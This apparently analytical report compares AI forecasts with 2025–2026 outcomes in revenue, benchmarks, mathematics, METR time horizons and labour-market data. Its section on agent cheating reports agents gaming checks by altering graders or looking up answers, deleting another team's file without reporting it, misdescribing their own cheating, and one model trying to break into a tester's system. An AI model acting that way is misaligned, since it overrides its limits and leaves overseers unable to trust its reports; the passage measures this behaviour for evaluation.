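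The errors were proportionally larger outside the benchmarks. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

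They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it.

AI companies' revenue kept beating forecasts in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, the most aggressive well-known scenario, projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then.

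### What company leaders promised

The heads of AI companies have made bolder predictions with shorter deadlines. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). In March Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, according to Fortune (2025). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

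| Claim | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Late. OpenAI's own researchers relied heavily on agents by August 2026, but most firms still use AI lightly |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Largely true at Anthropic by January 2026, but not elsewhere |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed for the economy as a whole |
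| Musk: AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Has not happened, except in narrow fields |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: his company and a team of mathematicians are "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem | January to July 2026 | A rival company did it in September 2026 |

Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses outside Anthropic, up from almost none three years earlier. Amodei's forecast of 90% therefore came true at his own company about ten months after he made it, but most other businesses were still far below 90%. The share of code AI writes is also a weak measure of the share of work it does. A programmer who spends the morning deciding what to build and has AI write all the code in the afternoon has still done much of the work. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Amodei's claim as false for a similar reason, calling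 the number of lines irrelevant.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the three claims about agents, 90% of code and superhuman intelligence as misses. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. But the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, and five is a very small sample, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence of how well company leaders forecast in general.

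People at AI companies have reasons to predict dates that are too early. Bold dates attract investors and staff, and people who see unreleased models working well inside the company may assume that other firms will soon use them just as successfully. But seeing those models also helps them forecast. Hassabis was off by only two months on a problem that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving by 2027, although his rivals solved it first.

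In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said the technology had improved about as fast as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size hardly matters to a forecast for 2050, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month promise.

Marcus, a sceptic like Brooks, also made a prediction that held up. He said that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the researcher Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct.

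### Who errs in which direction

Forecasters have mostly been too pessimistic about work that a model can do entirely on a computer and that someone can check quickly, such as competition problems, proofs and cybersecurity tasks. They have been too optimistic about things that need physical equipment or the cooperation of many people. AI revenue doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it depends on millions of customers yet grew faster than almost everyone expected, perhaps because customers can subscribe in minutes without reorganising anything.

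The forecaster's background matters too. Superforecasters start from how often similar events have happened, which works well for elections and wars but badly for something that has just begun to improve quickly, because the past contains few similar cases. The same caution helps them forecast adoption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of them compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because capabilities grow quickly while companies have to deal with one city and one regulation after another to put them to use.

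In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean, as Lifland and Erdil do.

Epoch AI suggests that participants predicted benchmark results more accurately than social effects partly because they had more good data to extrapolate from. A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a published score for each new model. Public concern depends on news that nobody can foresee and on what else people are worried about.

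Part of the difference, however, arises because a score cannot exceed 100%. A forecast of 62% therefore cannot be too low by a factor of two, while a revenue forecast can. On Cybench, participants expected AI to fail 38% of the tasks, and it failed 18%. Measured by failures, their forecast was off by a factor of about two, slightly more than the revenue forecast was.

Benchmark forecasts also did badly in 2021 and 2022, so the advantage seems to require a short horizon and a visible trend. When the Berkeley contest began, very few models had taken the MATH test, and nearly all their scores were low. Low scores are hard to extrapolate. If the odds that a model solves a problem double every three months, a score of 2% rises to only about 4% after three months, but to 14% after nine and 40% after fifteen. Someone who saw the first two-point gain and expected the same every three months would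 predict 12% after fifteen months. Todd says he made this kind of mistake in early 2025, and was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

The same problem explains some of the panel's forecasts. Its median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but the best model had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd notes that forecasters who mostly expected no large effect on output or employment by now were right. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of 5.7%.

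Forecasters who correctly predict a benchmark score also can't tell from it how a model will perform in a real job. Naam compares the length of tasks that models should be able to complete 80% of the time, based on benchmark trends, with the length they manage inside AI companies. The benchmark-based length is 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google.

People on every side are too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. One question was how AI would rank against human competitors in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

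## Whether success in mathematics and programming means useful work

Forecasters of almost every kind underestimated AI in mathematics, and its mathematical results in 2026 are the best evidence that it can do very hard intellectual work. But few people prove theorems for a living, and what these results mean for a programmer or an accountant depends on how AI got them and whether other kinds of work share the features of mathematics that made them possible.

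### Four results in mathematics

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to move the points of a space. It held that if a certain determinant, calculated from the map's slopes, has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the move. A counterexample meets this condition but moves two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample quickly, but mathematicians had failed to find one in 87 years.

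OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem cost millions of dollars in computing power. It shows that the standard equations for the flow of liquids and gases can break down and give infinite speeds. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. Their solution works without the outside force that pushes the fluid in OpenAI's version.

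In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers at once. They included work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous open problem in mathematics. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, called it the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" and thought people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. About six weeks after OpenAI's release, on the same day as the new Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude model.

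The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. About 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

According to the account summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone.

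### What an automatic check does

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, for example, you can write them as 2*a* and 2*b* and use the step 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). If you write 2(*a* − *b*) by mistake, Lean rejects the step, however convincing the surrounding text is. Within a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library had checked the whole proof and said they had "full confidence" in it.

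People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted to prove, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. If a definition were slightly wrong, Lean could correctly verify a proof of a different theorem. But reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

Proofs that have not been formally checked are riskier. The day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The company had supplied formal versions of many of its proofs, and a complete formal version cannot contain a sign error that breaks the argument.

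An automatic check also makes a field easier for machines to learn, as Marcus argued, because it can mark any number of practice answers. After training, developers can run a huge number of attempts and use the check to keep the few that work. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts should produce about ten correct proofs, and the checker will identify them.

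Suppose a model writes 10,000 business plans, of which ten are excellent, and the only quick test passes all the excellent plans but also 1% of the others. About 110 plans pass, and only one in eleven of them is excellent. Somebody has to read all of these, and may have to run the businesses for a year to find out which plans are excellent.

Programming falls between these cases. Tests can check whether a program's output is correct, but not whether other programmers will want to maintain it. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so this doesn't mean that half the changes were worse than a person's. But a test score overstates how much of the code is ready to use.

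Even a perfect check doesn't give people everything they want. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of them also wanted to know why. When Alpöge had AI put the proof into ordinary language, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty", and he is still working to absorb the mathematics.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how much work a model can do by itself. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, since models usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

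1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times with suitable tools. A program marks the results, and people review runs in which the model may have cheated.
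3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. If *b* is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

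| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. When adding the model to its chart, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

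METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

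### How far to trust the horizon

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) acknowledges that the older set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A few results on the longest tasks could therefore change the estimate a lot. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. She had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

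The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves out failed attempts, although a failure suggests that a task is harder than the successful times imply. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), including failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a doubling every three months, a factor of 2.3 equals less than four months of progress, so this uncertainty affects claims about today's models much more than claims about the trend.

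Fithian (2026) questions whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress in the trend less impressive and recent progress more impressive.

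The most important limitation is that each task comes with complete instructions and the people METR timed had never seen the project before. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need only 20 minutes. A reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* adds that most tasks longer than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, so longer tests may become less realistic as well as more expensive.

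### Errors over many steps

A 50% chance of success is too low for most paid work. As in long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If a job has 100 steps that must all be right, an agent with a 99% success rate per step finishes it about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time.

Time horizons follow a similar rule if failure is equally likely at every moment. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then 0.5 raised to the power *t* ÷ *h*, where *h* is the model's 50% horizon. That chance is 80% when *t* is 0.32 × *h*, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

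Real failures are less evenly spread across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, had mixed results on about a third, and always failed at the rest, where running it again won't help.

Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and its chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that writes code sees an error message when the program crashes, but one that misunderstands what a client wants may not find out until the client complains. Automatic checks therefore make agents more reliable while they work, as well as easier to train.

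### Whether programmers work faster

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and the developers took 19% longer on those tasks. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports this figure. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

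That error is a reason to distrust what users say about their own speed, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. It may also affect a recent survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the typical respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents clearly value the agents, but their answers don't measure how much more they produce.

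In METR's follow-up study, developers from the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both results were consistent with no effect. The absence of programmers who refused to take part could also have changed the results a lot. Suppose AI halves the time a task takes for half of all programmers and makes no difference for the rest. If all the programmers it helps refuse to take part, the study will find no effect, although the average saving across all programmers is 25%.

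METR has started looking for other methods, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as an example.

### Results on real work inside AI companies

OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Earlier figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

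Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its work is easy to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task from scratch if the agent failed. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, and saves about an hour. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Delegating saves time only if the checking time, as a percentage of the time the task would take the researcher, is lower than the agent's success rate.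 Here, that means checking must take less than about 83 minutes.

Naam uses the same data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that by September the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's kind of task, based on their scores on other benchmarks. This is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. (His lower ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's own model with itself.)

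Some critics have replied that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the agent is equally likely to fail at every moment, its 80% horizon falls from about a third of its 50% horizon on possible tasks to less than a tenth. Naam's ratios may therefore exaggerate how much worse the models are at real work. But employees give agents vague or impossible requests, and an agent that reports success on one can cause more trouble than an agent that says it is stuck.

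### How often agents cheat

An agent may also satisfy a check without doing the work. It might change the program that marks its answer, or search the internet for a solution it was supposed to find itself. The safety company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists several of the results:

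| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If an office gave each model 20 such jobs a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every six working days and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 12 or 13 times a day. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to detect cheating, so the rates in ordinary work could be quite different.

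The two Google models' cheating rates differ by a factor of almost eight, so how often deep learning models cheat varies, even among models from one company. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from cybersecurity tests. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI thinks the details of training matter a lot.

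AISI also found that asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In one case, AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, and set off a security alert.

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is much less of a problem in formal mathematics, because a model can't get a false proof past the proof checker Lean by making it sound convincing. Someone who asks an agent for a market analysis has no comparable check.

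### Work that depends on judgement

Some of METR's newer tasks have no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below" it.

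Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In September, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

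The claim that machine learning is mediocre because it is weak therefore no longer holds for mathematics or for much well-specified programming. That exception is already large, and the progress on test design suggests that it may grow. Models are still somewhat weak at work that requires judgement, but we can no longer reasonably infer from this that they can only repeat solutions they have seen.

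The criticism that models are unreliable is stronger. Agents still fail at most of the longer tasks OpenAI's researchers give them, and some widely available models cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. But some models are much less reliable than others, and unreliability matters less where a person or a program can easily check the result.

These results are weakest as evidence of economic value. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't make an insurer more productive, and saving a programmer an hour raises output only if the employer has other useful work for that hour.

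## Whether the gains show up in the economy

To find out whether the time AI saves makes a country richer, economists track several measures, from how many people use AI to how much the country produces per hour of work.

### Use by people and firms

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the same report puts the United States at only 28.3%, 24th in the world. If most countries are below 28.3%, the world average can hardly be 53%, so the two figures probably measure different things. Surveys differ in the people they sample and in whether they count someone who tried a chatbot once as a user.

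Figures for firms vary too. In a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June, 89% of the 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among the organisations that used AI, 44% were scaling it across the business, up from 38% a year earlier. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the French central bank, surveyed some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees. About 67% used generative AI, from 64% of the smallest firms to 83% of those with 1,000 employees or more.

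The French figure is probably more typical of ordinary firms, since most of McKinsey's respondents were executives or senior managers, many of them at very large companies. The number of firms using AI, like the number of people using it, doesn't measure how much of their work has changed.

### Gains to workers and firms

Stanford's report lists studies in which AI raised marketing output by 50%, software development productivity by 26%, and customer support productivity by about 15%. Such gains are smaller across a whole job. If AI makes a programmer 26% faster at writing code, and writing code is 30% of a 40-hour week, it saves about two and a half hours, or 6% of the week.

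In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% credited it with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant, a share that had not grown either. In France, 31% of firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains, or about 21% of all firms surveyed there.

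Part of the gap between workers and firms may come from people overestimating their own speed, as the programmers in METR's experiment did. Some of the saved time may also go into work that adds little to profit. But competition could keep profits flat even if the gains are real. If every translation agency halves its costs and passes the savings on to keep its clients, the clients get the benefit and the agencies' profits hardly change. Profit is therefore a good measure of whether a firm should expect to make much money from buying AI, but it doesn't reliably show how useful AI is to the economy.

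Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful 6% of firms were more likely to redesign their work around AI, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. This fits the view that adoption is slow, but well-run firms may be better both at redesigning work and at making money.

National accounts also miss most of what people get from free tools. Stanford's report estimates that generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion a year in consumer surplus by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $20 a month for a free chatbot gets $240 a year in surplus, none of which appears in GDP. The total is equivalent to roughly half a percent of American GDP, which is substantial for a technology this new. But such estimates depend on what people would pay for something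 they have never had to buy.

### Output per hour

American output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 2.1%, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. It also raised its estimate of quarterly growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020.

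Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the improvement began three years before ChatGPT, and the recent rate is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. These figures don't yet suggest that machine learning is transforming the economy.

The headline figures can't rule out a modest effect, though. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts Acemoglu's estimate at about 0.07 percentage points a year. The revision from 2.1% to 2.4% was four times as large, so nobody could tell from the headline figures whether he is right. The paper also cites an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years for the countries most exposed to AI. An extra 1.3 points a year would add almost 14% to output per hour over a decade and should become visible much sooner.

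### Growth from building and growth from using

Even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI was making people more productive, because building data centres raises output too. Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP as investment during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a use for the building. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips. Imports are not domestic output, so GDP rises by $4 billion. If the company builds another of the same size the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but doesn't grow further. If it then stops building, GDP falls back.

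Using the data centre brings gains separate from those of building it, such as a law firm handling more cases with the same staff. The gains from use can continue after construction ends, so they matter more to a forecast for 2050.

The latest American productivity figures combine the building of data centres with the work people do using AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth, mainly because it revised output growth up by 1.2 percentage points. Both activities count towards output, so we can't tell from the revision which of them grew. To separate them, economists would have to subtract data-centre investment, net of imports, from output, and the hours spent on construction from total hours worked. They could also look at industries that use a lot of AI but build little of it, such as law and insurance.

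Total AI investment is a poor substitute for this calculation. According to Stanford's report, corporate investment in AI was $582 billion worldwide in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. About $214 billion of this went to mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns a company without building anything.

### Young workers in America

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports the most widely quoted sign that AI is affecting jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations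 was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

The 19% gap does not mean AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from exposed occupations to the others, the totals become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody has lost work. Employment in the ADP sample as a whole rose by about 6%, and experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

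Some evidence points to AI as a cause. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since, and it remains after allowing for interest rates and remote work. Young people's employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them. But the gap shrinks after allowing for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect.

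Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason for caution. Using public data on American industries, they compared the employment of young and older workers in exposed and other industries, and found a relative fall of about 16% for the young in exposed industries by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18% for the 2008–09 recession, so young office workers can evidently lose ground for reasons other than language models. But in those recessions exposed industries also cut older workers, whereas this time older workers' employment seems to have held up.

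### Why studies in other countries disagree

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. It compared how chatbot users' pay and hours changed after ChatGPT appeared with the changes for similar people who did not use chatbots. The difference was close to zero, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 2% up to December 2024. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

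The American study compares occupations, so anything else that hurt office jobs after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. The Danish study compares workplaces, so it misses any effect of AI that spreads to workplaces without it. For example, accountancy firms with AI might hire fewer juniors because software does junior work, and also take clients from firms without AI, which would then hire fewer juniors too. If hiring fell equally at both, the measured effect would be zero even though AI caused the whole decline. Firms without AI may also hire less because they expect to adopt it soon.

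The dates also matter, because the Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before most of the progress in agents, and the American gap has grown since then. Definitions of adoption differ too. An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which Meng and Chen cite, found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. It identified those firms by their advertisements for staff with AI skills, and a firm that recruits AI specialists is probably changing more of its work than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot.

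French data show that hiring can fall while the number of jobs holds steady. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. If a company of 100 people used to hire ten and lose ten each year, and now hires seven and loses seven, it still has 100 people, but three fewer graduates get jobs there each year.

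Canada may have a similar pattern. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. But employment totals don't show how likely unemployed people are to find work, and the Bank of Canada found that those from highly exposed occupations had become less likely to do so, relative to those from less exposed ones.

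Remote work complicates all these comparisons because the jobs people can do from home are mostly computer jobs, which are also the most exposed to AI. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study of 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries that disputes the usual emphasis on AI and suggests hybrid work as an alternative explanation. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, but some sign that it was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Their result does not contradict the 19% gap, because graduates who take less exposed or worse jobs are not unemployed.

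Managers have so far overestimated how often AI would reduce their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction, though 39% now expect one in the coming year.

There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible contributor. There is no good evidence of large job losses across the economy. This pattern is consistent with slow adoption, but also with the early stages of a faster change, because firms can usually stop recruiting long before they are ready to dismiss experienced staff.

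### What AI companies earn and spend

The gains are much clearer at the companies that sell AI. According to Stanford's report, revenue at the leading ones is growing at historically fast rates. Customers probably wouldn't keep spending more on AI if they considered it worthless.

But a customer's payment to an AI company shows only that the customer expects a benefit. The payment may also replace another purchase. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because AI coding tools let it build its own. If a firm pays $50,000 for AI instead of $80,000 for software, the AI company gains $50,000 in revenue while the firm saves $30,000. AI companies' revenue can therefore grow much faster than the benefit to the economy.

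Those sales also come with heavy costs. According to Stanford's report, the leading companies' spending on computing power has risen significantly in a year, and infrastructure spending has reached record levels. Customers face costs too, and about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their organisation's use of it, though most expected their organisation to invest more.

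An AI company that buys computing power in advance is betting on future sales. If it buys $5 billion of chips that last five years, it has to earn $1 billion a year from them, on top of the cost of electricity and staff, to get its money back. If sales stop growing after it has ordered the chips, it can lose a lot of money even though its existing customers are as satisfied as before.

Heavy losses or falling share prices at AI companies would therefore not show that their products were useless. If several companies sell equally good models, competition may push prices down until none makes much profit, while customers get excellent tools cheaply. Telecoms companies lost fortunes on fibre-optic cables around 2000, but people used the cables for decades afterwards. High share prices would also be poor evidence that AI was transforming the economy.

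### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offered an explanation for why wide use of a new technology may at first bring little measured gain in productivity. To benefit from technologies like electricity or computers, firms have to train staff and redesign how they work. National statistics count the hours spent on this but mostly don't count the new routines as output, so productivity seems to stall or fall. Later the routines help produce more goods and services, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

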